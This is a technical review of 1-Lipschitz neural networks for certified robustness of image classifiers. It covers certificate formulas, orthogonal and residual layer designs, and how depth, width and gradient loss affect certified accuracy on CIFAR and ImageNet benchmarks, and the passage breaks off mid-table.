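# Depth, Width and Certified Accuracy in 1-Lipschitz Residual Networks

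## Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz networks and residual blocks

The output of a 1-Lipschitz neural network never changes by more than its input does. Researchers build such networks mostly for classifying images, as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but that an ordinary network misclassifies. Most defences are empirical. They withstand the attacks their designers tried, but stronger attacks have repeatedly broken them. With a 1-Lipschitz network, one can prove for each image that no alteration below a certain size changes the prediction. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that the proof takes little compute, because a single run of the network yields both the prediction and its guarantee.

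The best-known alternative is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that it held the top places on the public leaderboard in September 2023. But its guarantee is probabilistic, usually with a 0.1% chance of error. It is also so slow that researchers typically test it on just 1% of the validation images of ImageNet, the largest of the usual datasets.

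### The certificate

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean (ℓ2) length. An image here is a list of pixel values, so the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

A classifier turns an image into one raw score per class, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result on which everything else rests:

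safe radius = margin / (√2 × Lipschitz constant)

If an attacker adds a perturbation of length ε to the input, the logit vector moves by at most K·ε. A move of that length shrinks the gap between the true class's logit and a rival's the most when it lowers the true logit and raises the rival's by K·ε/√2 each, which reduces the gap by √2·K·ε. As long as the margin is larger than √2·K·ε, the prediction does not change.

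For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, the required margin is √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. If an image's true class has a logit of 0.90 and the best rival has 0.60, the margin is 0.30 and the safe radius is 0.21, so the image counts as certified. If the true logit were 0.75, the network would still classify the image correctly, but the safe radius would be only 0.106, too small for a certificate at 36/255.

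A margin certifies a radius only if the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 in the worst direction reduces it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network guarantees a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula above requires a margin of only 0.34.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the safe radius is at least ε. Papers also call it verified robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA). Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed images. A misclassified image does not count towards certified accuracy, even if the network's prediction is provably stable around it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because the proof uses only a worst-case bound and an image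 without a certificate may still be safe.

### Keeping the constant under control

The Lipschitz constant of a network is bounded by the product of its layers' constants. If one layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to K₁ and the next by up to K₂, the two together can stretch them by at most K₁·K₂. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. Twenty layers with a constant of only 1.1 each give a bound of about 6.7, and every safe radius shrinks by that factor.

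The product is also only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times the true constant for an ordinarily trained network. Certifying a finished network this way is close to hopeless, so the constant has to be controlled through the network's design or training.

One approach makes every layer 1-Lipschitz by construction, so that the product of their Lipschitz constants is at most 1 whatever the weights. The simplest version divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, but this can leave the other singular values very small, which weakens the gradient as it passes back through the layer. Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, start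 from any square matrix B, form A = B − Bᵀ, and compute (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal, so training can adjust B freely. For convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, they do the same in the Fourier domain, where a convolution becomes many small matrix multiplications. In their tests, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transposed matrix, which is also orthogonal, so the gradient keeps its length too, a property called gradient norm preservation.

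The activation functions between the linear layers need the same property. ReLU, the standard choice, sets negative values to zero, so it turns the pair (−3, 2) into the shorter vector (0, 2). MaxMin sorts the pair into (2, −3), which has the same length as the original. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) points out that sorting only permutes the values, which preserves length in both the forward and backward passes. MaxMin has since replaced ReLU in most of these networks.

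The other approach leaves the layers unconstrained and puts the Lipschitz constant into the training objective. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) introduced this method, called GloRo, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. At each training step, GloRo computes an upper bound on the constant as the product of the layers' largest singular values. It also adds an artificial class that means "not certified". The logit of this class is the highest value of fᵢ(x) + ε·Kᵢ over all rival classes i, where Kᵢ bounds how fast the gap between the predicted class and class i can close. In the example above, with a rival at 0.60, a constant of 1 and ε at 36/255, the artificial logit is 0.80, which is below a true logit of 0.90 but above one of 0.75.

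The artificial class is never the right answer, so the usual classification loss penalizes every training image whose margin is too small for the current Lipschitz constant. Training can reduce that penalty by widening the margin or shrinking the constant. The finished network's constant need not be exactly 1, but dividing the logits by it would make the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction or safe radius. Its certified accuracy is therefore directly comparable with that of a network that is 1-Lipschitz by construction.

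### Residual blocks whose constant is known

A residual block adds its input x to the output of a learned branch g, giving x + g(x). This design made very deep ordinary networks trainable, but it does not guarantee a 1-Lipschitz block, because the sum can have a Lipschitz constant as high as 2 even when g is 1-Lipschitz. Designers have found several ways to avoid this problem.

| Block | Formula | What fixes its constant |
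|---|---|---|
| Average | (1−a)x + a·g(x), with g 1-Lipschitz and a between 0 and 1 | The two terms stretch distances by at most 1−a and a, which add up to 1 |
| Convex potential layer | x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx+b) | It is a downhill step on a convex function, short enough that two points never move apart |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx+b), with T diagonal | It is 1-Lipschitz whenever T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, and the choice of T ensures this |
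| Linear residual block | x + Conv(x) | The sum is itself a single convolution with a computable largest singular value |
| Orthogonalized residual layer | Qx, where Q is the matrix I+V after orthogonalization | Q is orthogonal, so the constant is exactly 1 |

Trockman and Kolter used the average and learned the value of a during training. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that includes the average as an option. Another option splits the channels in two, applies g to one half and leaves the other unchanged.

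Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced the convex potential layer in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. In the formula, W is a weight matrix or a convolution, ‖W‖ is its largest singular value and σ is ReLU. The researchers estimate ‖W‖ by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ until it lines up with the direction that W stretches most. One iteration per training step is enough because the weights change slowly, but they run 100 for the final certificates.

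Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, found that the convex potential layer, orthogonal layers and several others can all be derived from one matrix inequality. They also used it to derive SLL, which gives each hidden unit its own divisor instead of dividing everything by ‖W‖², as the convex potential layer does. These divisors are the diagonal entries of T. The i-th entry is the sum over j of |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ·qⱼ/qᵢ, where the q's are learned positive numbers. Setting T to ‖W‖² times the identity gives the convex potential layer. Their proof requires an activation that acts on each value separately with a slope between 0 and 1, so for both blocks it covers ReLU but not the length-preserving MaxMin.

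The linear residual block has no nonlinearity inside it. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) stack such blocks with a MaxMin activation after each, call the result LiResNet, and control its Lipschitz constant with GloRo. The block can represent only functions that a plain convolution can also represent, but they argue that it makes training easier because the skip connection helps gradients propagate through a deep stack. The *Recipe* paper of Hu and colleagues applies the same idea to dense layers. It orthogonalizes I+V by a Cholesky decomposition, which gives the same result as Gram–Schmidt and typically takes half as long as the Cayley transform.

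All of this holds for the formulas, but the code that implements them can contain errors. Power iteration approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early understates the constant and overstates the safe radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo's reference code that found exploitable errors: one demonstration model had certificates for 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded. Boissin and colleagues found that a published activation function had a constant of √2, where its inventors had claimed 1. Araujo and colleagues had to correct their own results after finding an implementation error. The *Recipe* paper lists their largest network at 65.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at 51.3% for the radius 108/255. A later table in *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), lists 64.8% and 47.1%,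 presumably the corrected numbers. A one-point difference between two designs could therefore come from an implementation error.

### Depth, width and the test images

The depth L of a network is the number of blocks in its backbone, the main stack between the first layer and the final classification layers. The width W is the number of channels in each block. The literature also uses W for weight matrices, as in the formulas above, but from here on W is the width. A layer that mixes W channels into W new ones needs on the order of W² weights, so the parameter count grows roughly as L·W².

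Papers abbreviate a network's shape by its depth and width, so L32W1024 means 32 blocks of 1,024 channels. LipNeXt, a convolution-free 1-Lipschitz design, has 64 million parameters at L32W1024 and 256 million at L32W2048. Hu and colleagues also built it with a billion parameters in five shapes, from 8 blocks of 8,192 channels to 128 blocks of 2,048.

The rule covers only the backbone, and total parameter counts can be misleading. The largest network of Meunier and colleagues has 236 million parameters, but its 120 convolutional layers are only 70 channels wide and, with 3×3 filters, have about 5 million weights in total. One of the dense layers that follow, with 4,096 features, has nearly 17 million.

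The benchmarks are four labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, with 500 training images per class at 64×64 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, which researchers usually crop to 224×224 pixels.

The standard radius of 36/255, which assumes pixel values between 0 and 1, is a convention. Trockman and Kolter adopted it to stay comparable with earlier work, and later papers did the same. Many also report 72/255 and 108/255, which require margins of about 0.40 and 0.60. For ImageNet, some add a radius of 1, as is customary in randomized smoothing, which requires a margin of 1.41. These perturbations are small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each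 value by about 0.65 on the usual 0–255 scale. An ImageNet crop has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 allows almost the same change per value.

### The puzzle

Larger networks have generally performed better in ordinary image classification. High-capacity residual networks and transformers beat plain convolutional networks in clean accuracy on the major datasets, as Hu and colleagues note in the LiResNet paper. Certified accuracy did not show a similar improvement with size. In the comparison table in *LipNeXt*, Trockman and Kolter's largest network, with 21 million parameters, reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% on CIFAR-10, while the largest SLL network, with eleven times as many parameters, reached 64.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2%, while a rival design with 39 million reached 24.7%. These networks also differ in their layers and training,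 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

For years, networks built for certification gained far less from size than ordinary networks did, although in theory they should have gained more. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke had shown that fitting data with a smooth function, as robustness requires, can take many times more parameters than fitting it with a jagged one, by a factor that grows with the number of input values.

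## Early experiments with deeper networks

The first convolutional networks that could test this theory appeared in 2019. Researchers could already make dense layers orthogonal, but their 1-Lipschitz convolutions relied on loose bounds, lost expressive power during training or needed too much computation. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque et al., 2019) introduced BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), which builds an orthogonal convolution from simple steps. Each step splits the vector of channel values at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel, which preserves the total length. Combining a chain of horizontal and vertical steps with an orthogonal mixing of the channels therefore gives an orthogonal convolution.

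### Two to four convolutions

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of network on CIFAR-10, five times each. The small network has two convolutional and two dense layers (0.21 million parameters) and reached a certified accuracy of 50.0% at the usual radius of 36/255. The large network has four convolutional and three dense layers (2.47 million parameters) and reached 58.3%. On MNIST, the same increase in size raised certified accuracy from 45.8% to 56.4% at a radius of 1.58.

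The large network is deeper, but it also has more channels, and its dense layers have 512 hidden units instead of 100. Based on the layer sizes, the dense layers contain about 96% of its parameters. Dense weights alone do not seem to help much, though, since a purely dense network with 5.3 million parameters also reached only 50.0%.

The gain also depended on how the convolutions were constrained. When Li and colleagues divided each convolution by its largest singular value instead of using BCOP, the larger network raised certified accuracy from 48.0% to 53.6%. When they divided by a cruder upper bound on that value, certified accuracy fell from 44.7% with the small network to 43.4% with the larger one.

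In 2021, Trockman and Kolter put their Cayley layers into the same large architecture and reached 59.2% certified accuracy, compared with 58.3% for BCOP in their own runs. Capping the network's Lipschitz constant at 0.85 instead of 1 raised certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.3% to 74.4%. A one-point lead in certified accuracy can therefore come from a different balance between clean and certified accuracy rather than from better layers.

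Trockman and Kolter then widened every layer. Certified accuracy rose from 59.5% at the original width to 60.9% at twice the width and 61.1% at three times, but it was 60.4% at six times and 61.0% at eight. At eight times the width, the convolutions have about 64 times as many weights. They trained all these networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and warned that the wider ones might need more. Even so, the results were an early sign that the gains from width level off. They did not test networks that were much deeper, but suggested that orthogonal convolutions might show their real advantage there.

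### From 5 to 40 layers

Singla and Feizi (2021) tested deeper networks in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*. Their layer, SOC, takes a convolution whose matrix A equals −Aᵀ and computes exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, which is always orthogonal. It does this by convolving the input with the same filter repeatedly and adding up the results. They used 6 terms of the series in training and 12 for the certificates, and proved that the missing terms change each layer by at most about 0.0000024.

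Singla and Feizi built networks called LipConvnets, with 5 to 40 convolutional layers and no residual connections. A LipConvnet has five stages, each of which ends by halving the height and width of the image, and deeper versions add the same number of layers to every stage. They trained networks of each depth with SOC and with BCOP. A follow-up, *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021), changed the activation, the loss and, for CIFAR-100, the last layer. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

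| Layers | CIFAR-10: BCOP | CIFAR-10: SOC | CIFAR-10: SOC, follow-up | CIFAR-100: BCOP | CIFAR-100: SOC | CIFAR-100: SOC, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| 10 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| 15 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 63.0 | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.5 |
| 20 | 52.1 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 22.5 | 29.2 | 34.8 |
| 25 | 49.9 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
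| 30 | 43.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 14.0 | 28.7 | 34.2 |
| 35 | 41.7 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 10.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 38.9 | 54.4 | 59.0 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 32.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the original SOC networks rose 2.8 points between 5 and 20 layers, then fell 7.6 points by 40 layers. BCOP's accuracy peaked at 10 layers and then fell almost 20 points. On CIFAR-100, depth hardly affected SOC's accuracy, while BCOP's fell from 28.7% to 8.7%.

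With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling standard error of about half a point, and the tables do not include repeated runs. The differences between 10 and 25 layers of SOC are therefore close to noise, but the fall to 54.4% is far too large to be noise. Clean accuracy also fell, from 76.4% at 20 layers to 71.6% at 40, so the deepest networks were worse at classification itself, not only at certification.

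These are the best-controlled depth comparisons of the period, because the layer type, loss and schedule stayed the same within each column. However, the parameter count grew with depth. Based on the channel numbers, every five extra layers add roughly 3.1 million weights to an SOC network. Three quarters of those weights go into the last stage, where the image has shrunk to 2×2 positions and little spatial detail is left to process.

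Singla and Feizi also trained every depth for 200 epochs from the same initial learning rate, on a single graphics card. At their reported speeds, the 40-layer SOC network took about eight hours to train. Training for longer or with a lower learning rate might have helped the deep networks more than the shallow ones, but they did not report trying either.

Both layers are orthogonal and preserve the gradient norm, so this cannot explain why BCOP did so much worse. Singla and Feizi point to several weaknesses of BCOP. It can represent only some orthogonal convolutions, and for a 3×3 filter it has to keep five matrices orthogonal throughout training, which is known to make optimization difficult.

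Another possible reason is that an SOC layer works much like a residual block. The series for exp(A) begins with I, so the layer passes its input through unchanged and adds corrections to it. When the weights are small, the layer is close to the identity. Singla and Feizi used weight decay, which keeps weights small, for SOC but not for BCOP. No experiment in their paper isolates this effect.

The follow-up showed that part of the decline was avoidable. Singla and colleagues replaced MaxMin with a Householder activation. When MaxMin swaps two values, it reflects the pair across a diagonal line. The Householder activation also reflects pairs across a line, but training can adjust the line's angle, which starts at the value that gives MaxMin.

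On CIFAR-10, changing the activation alone raised the 40-layer network from 54.4% to 58.1% and the 35-layer network from 58.5% to 61.1%, but did not improve the 20-layer network. The new activation seems to have helped mainly by making deep stacks easier to train. If the benefit came mainly from the greater variety of functions it can represent, shallow networks should have gained more than they did.

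The second change, which subtracts a multiple of the certified radius from the loss for correctly classified images, mattered most at larger radii. At 108/255, it raised the 20-layer network's certified accuracy from 31.0% to 36.0%, a larger difference than the 3.7 points between the best and worst depths trained with the new loss. The 20-layer network was again the best, and the 40-layer network, at 32.9%, was only half a point ahead of the 5-layer one.

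On CIFAR-100, changing the last layer made more difference than changing the depth. An orthogonal last layer keeps the weight vectors of all 100 classes at right angles, so training cannot turn one without turning others. Singla and colleagues required only that each vector have length 1. The certificate then divides the gap between two logits by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors, which is √2 when they are at right angles. Relaxing the constraint in this way gained between 3.8 and 4.7 points at every depth except 40 layers, while the original SOC networks differed by only 1.6 points between their best and worst depths.

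### Residual connections

Li and colleagues deliberately left out residual connections, although they were an obvious remedy. They objected to blocks that output the equal average of the input x and a 1-Lipschitz branch g(x). If a small change v in the input changes the output of g by u, which is no longer than v, the block's output changes by (u + v)/2. This is as long as v only if u equals v, so the block can preserve every length only if g does nothing except add a constant to its input. A useful block of this kind therefore has to lose some gradient norm. They also argued that orthogonal layers already make training stable enough without residual connections.

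Residual connections did not always hurt certification. In 2018, Eric Wong and colleagues had used a different method that directly optimizes a bound on the worst-case loss. Their residual network reached 52.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.6% for their version of the four-convolution architecture.

Trockman and Kolter were less successful. They used their weighted-average blocks to build 1-Lipschitz versions of two standard residual networks, ResNet9 and WideResNet10-10, but report that they could not improve certified accuracy. They give no certified figures, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

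The residual networks did better than the plain one against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Under perturbations of up to 36/255, ResNet9 classified 71.2% of test images correctly and WideResNet10-10 classified 73.2%. The plain network classified 62.0% correctly when the researchers trained it to resist attacks too. For these runs, they rescaled the input pixels, which raised the bound on the Lipschitz constant to about 4.1, and the plain network's certified accuracy fell to 38.7%. The residual networks also used pooling to shrink the image, while the plain network rearranged pixels into extra channels without losing any. The averaging, the pooling or both could have kept certified accuracy from improving.

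Singla and Feizi trained some residual networks for ordinary accuracy but did not certify any. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, BCOP reached a clean accuracy of 92.4% and SOC 94.2%, a gap of 1.9 points before rounding. The gap was 11.5 points in the 40-layer LipConvnets, which have no residual connections. They conjectured that residual connections let the gradient bypass the convolutions, so a layer that is hard to train does less damage.

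Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, used residual connections in a deep certified network with better results. Their layer turns any filter V into the orthogonal convolution (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V. Multiplying V by a constant does not change the result, whereas small weights pull an SOC layer towards the identity. But Xu and colleagues found that small changes to V could alter the layer abruptly, and deep networks then had trouble converging. To smooth training, they initialised layers with equal numbers of input and output channels as the identity, and gave the intermediate layers a residual connection with fixed weights, 0.5x + 0.5g(x).

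With 40 layers, their network reached 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and 34.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.0% and 32.6% for the follow-up SOC networks of the same depth. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than that of any SOC network in the table, so 40 layers need not be worse than 15 or 20. It is uncertain how much the residual connection contributed, because the new layer, the starting point and the residual connection all changed together. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that averaging blocks always fail.

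### Hundreds of millions of parameters

The convex potential layer avoids averaging. Meunier and colleagues trained stacks of up to 1,000 of these layers. Each layer outputs as many channels as it receives, so they added channels filled with zeros and reduced the size with pooling or a non-square matrix.

They certified networks in sizes from S to XL. The XL network, with 236 million parameters, reached 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It had 96 times as many parameters as the large BCOP network and scored about 6 points higher, a gain of slightly less than one point per doubling of parameters. Between the small and large BCOP networks, the gain had been more than two points per doubling. The 40-layer LOT network was already within a point of the XL result.

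The SLL network of Araujo and colleagues added little more. Its XL version reached 64.8%, by the later and presumably corrected figure.

Parameter counts turned out to be a poor guide for comparing different designs. Wang and Manchester introduced the sandwich layer in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023). They started from an existing method that bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network at once by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem over matrices. They found a way to write the weights so that the network satisfies this bound whatever values training produces, and every network that satisfies the bound can be written this way.

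On CIFAR-100, their small network with 3 million parameters had about the same clean accuracy as an SLL network with 118 million. On Tiny-ImageNet, their network with 10 million parameters was about 4.5 points more accurate than an SLL network with 314 million. Certified accuracy showed the same pattern. The 39-million-parameter network that beat the billion-parameter SLL network on Tiny-ImageNet was a sandwich network.

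The number of convolutional layers rose from 4 to 120, but most of the added parameters went into dense layers, so the increase from 58.3% to 64.4% should not be attributed to depth.

The papers also used different training methods. Li and colleagues, like Trockman and Kolter, used a hinge loss, which falls to zero once an image's margin reaches a target. Their target corresponded to a certified radius of 0.5, about three and a half times the radius at which they reported results. Singla and colleagues used cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margin grows, but more and more slowly. They found that adding a term for the radius raised certified accuracy. That term alone added five points at 108/255 in a 20-layer network, so a six-point gain between papers with different layers, losses and schedules is weak evidence of what depth contributed.

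## First explanation: gradients shrink with depth

The oldest explanation for the weak effect of depth is that the training gradient shrinks as it passes back through the network. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed it for dense networks in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, and Li and colleagues extended it to convolutional ones. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss from the output towards the input, multiplying it at each layer by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. If the layer is 1-Lipschitz, no singular value of that matrix exceeds 1, so the multiplication can preserve or reduce the gradient's norm but cannot increase it.

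In an ordinary network, a layer that halves the gradient does little harm, because another layer can double it. No layer in a 1-Lipschitz network can lengthen the gradient, so the losses accumulate. If every layer keeps 90% of the gradient's length, 35% is left after 10 layers and 4% after 30. Even if every layer keeps 99%, only 74% is left after 30.

### Slow learning and small margins

Singla and colleagues explain that the layers nearest the input train slowly because they receive the smallest gradients. How much this matters depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a gradient that shrinks to 4% of its original length produces steps that are 4% of their original size. Adam, which Li and colleagues used, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels most of the shrinkage when it is steady.

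No optimizer can cancel the effect on the margins, because the Jacobians that carry the gradient back also determine how steeply the logits change as the image changes. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 per unit of distance. Suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from the nearest decision boundary. If the gap grows at the full rate from the boundary to the image, the margin is 1.41 and the certified radius is 1. At 4% of that rate, the margin is 0.06 and the certified radius is 0.04. The image then has no certificate at 36/255, although it is still just as far from the boundary.

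Brau and colleagues describe the best possible certificate, which is the distance to the decision boundary. The gradient of that distance has length 1 almost everywhere, so a two-class network whose score changes more slowly underestimates the distance.

### A theorem about ReLU networks

Anil and colleagues proved that a network with common activations such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh must be linear if the gradient of its output with respect to its input has length 1 almost everywhere. Their theorem covers networks with a single output, weight matrices with no singular value above 1, and activations that act on each value separately, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1.

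The proof works backwards from the output. The gradient's length is at most the product of one factor per layer, and no factor exceeds 1, so a gradient of length 1 requires every factor to equal 1. The last weight matrix is a single row w. The activation before it multiplies the i-th entry of w by its slope dᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the result must still have length 1. This requires the sum of (1 − dᵢ²)wᵢ² to be zero. No term in that sum is negative, so each must be zero. Either unit i has slope 1 almost everywhere, or its weight is zero and it has no effect on the output. The units that affect the output pass their values on unchanged, up to a constant, so the last two weight matrices merge into one. Repeating the argument removes each earlier activation in turn, down to the input.

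A ReLU unit has slope 1 only when its value is positive, so a ReLU network can keep the whole gradient only if the units that carry it stay on. Those units then act linearly, because switching off is a ReLU's only nonlinearity. If half the units in a layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all the layer's units, the gradient keeps about 0.71 of its length. Networks without the 1-Lipschitz constraint make up for this with larger weights.

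A 1-Lipschitz ReLU classifier can still be nonlinear, because its gradient does not need to have length 1 everywhere, but the theorem implies a trade-off between slope and nonlinearity. Anil and colleagues observed this trade-off on MNIST. They trained ReLU networks and sorting networks with orthogonal weights and allowed both a Lipschitz constant of 10. On the training images, the singular values of the sorting network's Jacobian lay between 9 and 10, while the ReLU network's were spread between 4 and 8.

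The ReLU networks had also become less nonlinear. Without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the images. Under tighter constraints, units were active on more images. In the worst case, about 10% of units were active on every image and so contributed no nonlinearity.

### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

The remedy is to combine orthogonal layers with an activation that preserves length, such as MaxMin. A second theorem by Anil and colleagues shows that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, all singular values of its weight matrices can be set to 1, making the layers orthogonal, without changing the function it computes. The gradient cannot have a component along any direction with a smaller singular value, because that would have shortened it.

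A matrix divided by its largest singular value can also be orthogonal, but training rarely makes it so. In a small example from Li and colleagues, the aim is to maximize 2a + b, where a and b are the diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix and neither may exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. But the gradient always points in the direction (2, 1), so dividing by the larger entry after each step makes the matrix converge to a = 1 and b = 0.5.

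In their own networks, Li and colleagues did the division inside each forward pass, which worked better, but many singular values still fell to almost zero during training. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where networks built this way had lower certified accuracy than those with orthogonal convolutions.

Preserving the gradient also restricts the rest of the network. Li and colleagues removed batch normalization, which rescales values, and replaced pooling with a rearrangement of pixels. They also had to change how convolutions treat the edges of the image. Networks usually surround the image with zeros, but then half of a filter has no effect at the left edge and the other half has none at the right edge. The remaining weights must preserve length at each edge, so both halves have to be zero, which leaves a filter one pixel wide. Li and colleagues instead let the filter wrap around to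 the opposite edge.

To compare activations, both groups estimated Wasserstein distances, which measure how far apart two collections of images are. The distance is the largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average outputs on the two collections. Apart from sampling error, a 1-Lipschitz network can therefore only underestimate the distance, so a higher estimate means a better network. The best function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, which makes the task unusually sensitive to lost gradient. The table shows the estimated distances between real and generated images. Anil and colleagues used dense networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues used five convolutional layers for STL-10, another image dataset.

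| Images | Weights | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Divided by largest singular value | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| MNIST | Orthogonal | 1.40 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Divided by largest singular value | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Orthogonal | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| STL-10 | Divided by largest singular value | 7.06 | 7.39 |
| STL-10 | Orthogonal | 8.28 | 9.91 |

On STL-10, switching from ReLU to MaxMin added 1.63 with orthogonal convolutions. With the other convolutions it added only 0.33, which is less than the variation between runs. The explanation predicts this, because a better activation cannot help much if the convolutions still shrink the gradient.

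Anil and colleagues also varied the depth of networks trained to estimate the distance between two distributions. The true distance was exactly 1, and the best function was a cone in a high-dimensional space. With 512 input dimensions, going from 3 to 7 layers raised the estimate from 0.46 to 0.49 with ReLU and from 0.72 to 0.88 with MaxMin. This is direct evidence that lost gradient can stop a network from benefiting from depth, although the task is artificial and seven layers is not deep.

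The same experiment included FullSort, which sorts all the values in a layer together instead of in pairs, and it reached 1.00 with three layers. Both activations only reorder values, so they preserve the gradient norm equally well. The difference between 0.72 and 1.00 must therefore have another cause.

In classification, the gains from MaxMin were smaller. With orthogonal weights, it reduced the error rate on MNIST from 1.54% to 1.25%. In a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with no Lipschitz constraint, it lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 94.6%, so its advantage seems to depend on the constraint. These figures are for clean accuracy, but Anil and colleagues also report larger margins with MaxMin on MNIST when they limited how much each pixel could change.

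### What Householder activations add

Singla and colleagues proved that continuity tightly restricts activations of this kind. Suppose an activation multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix Q₁ on one side of a flat boundary and by a different orthogonal matrix Q₂ on the other. The activation is continuous only if both matrices give the same result on the boundary, which requires Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ), where v is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The factor in brackets is a reflection across the boundary. MaxMin and Householder activations both have this form.

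Replacing MaxMin with Householder activations helped the deepest networks most on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, with the relaxed last layer used for both activations, the change raised certified accuracy by between about half a point and just over one point for networks with 5 to 35 layers, and by 3.1 points at 40 layers.

The deepest networks gained the most from the Householder activation, but this does not further support the explanation. MaxMin already preserves the gradient norm exactly, so the Householder activation had no lost gradient to restore. Something else must have made the 40-layer networks hard to train.

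### How much gradient residual blocks lose

When a residual block takes the equal average of a skip connection and a 1-Lipschitz branch, the gradient it passes back is the average of the unchanged gradient from the skip connection and the gradient from the branch. If the branch preserves the gradient's length but turns it by an angle θ, the block multiplies the length by cos(θ/2). At a right angle this factor is 0.71, so 20 blocks leave about 0.1% of the length. At 60 degrees, they leave about 6%.

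The right angle is a realistic case because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random orthogonal branch turns almost any gradient by nearly 90 degrees. A stack of such blocks therefore starts training with very little gradient at the input. If the branch starts as the identity instead, the two halves of the gradient coincide and none of it is lost at first. This may partly explain why the 40-layer LOT network of Xu, Li and Li trained well with averaging blocks, since its orthogonal layers started as the identity wherever possible.

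The gradient shrinks less if the branch has less weight. With a weight of 0.1 for the branch and 0.9 for the skip connection, and gradients through the two at right angles, 91% of the gradient norm remains after one block and 14% after 20. But each block then changes its input only slightly. Trockman and Kolter learn the weight during training, so the network can avoid the shrinkage by using almost only the skip connection or almost only the branch.

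The convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues, x − (2/‖W‖²)Wᵀσ(Wx+b), loses gradient in a different way. When all its units are active, the layer multiplies a direction with singular value s by 1 − 2s²/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value:

| s/‖W‖ | Factor | Share of length kept |
|---|---|---|
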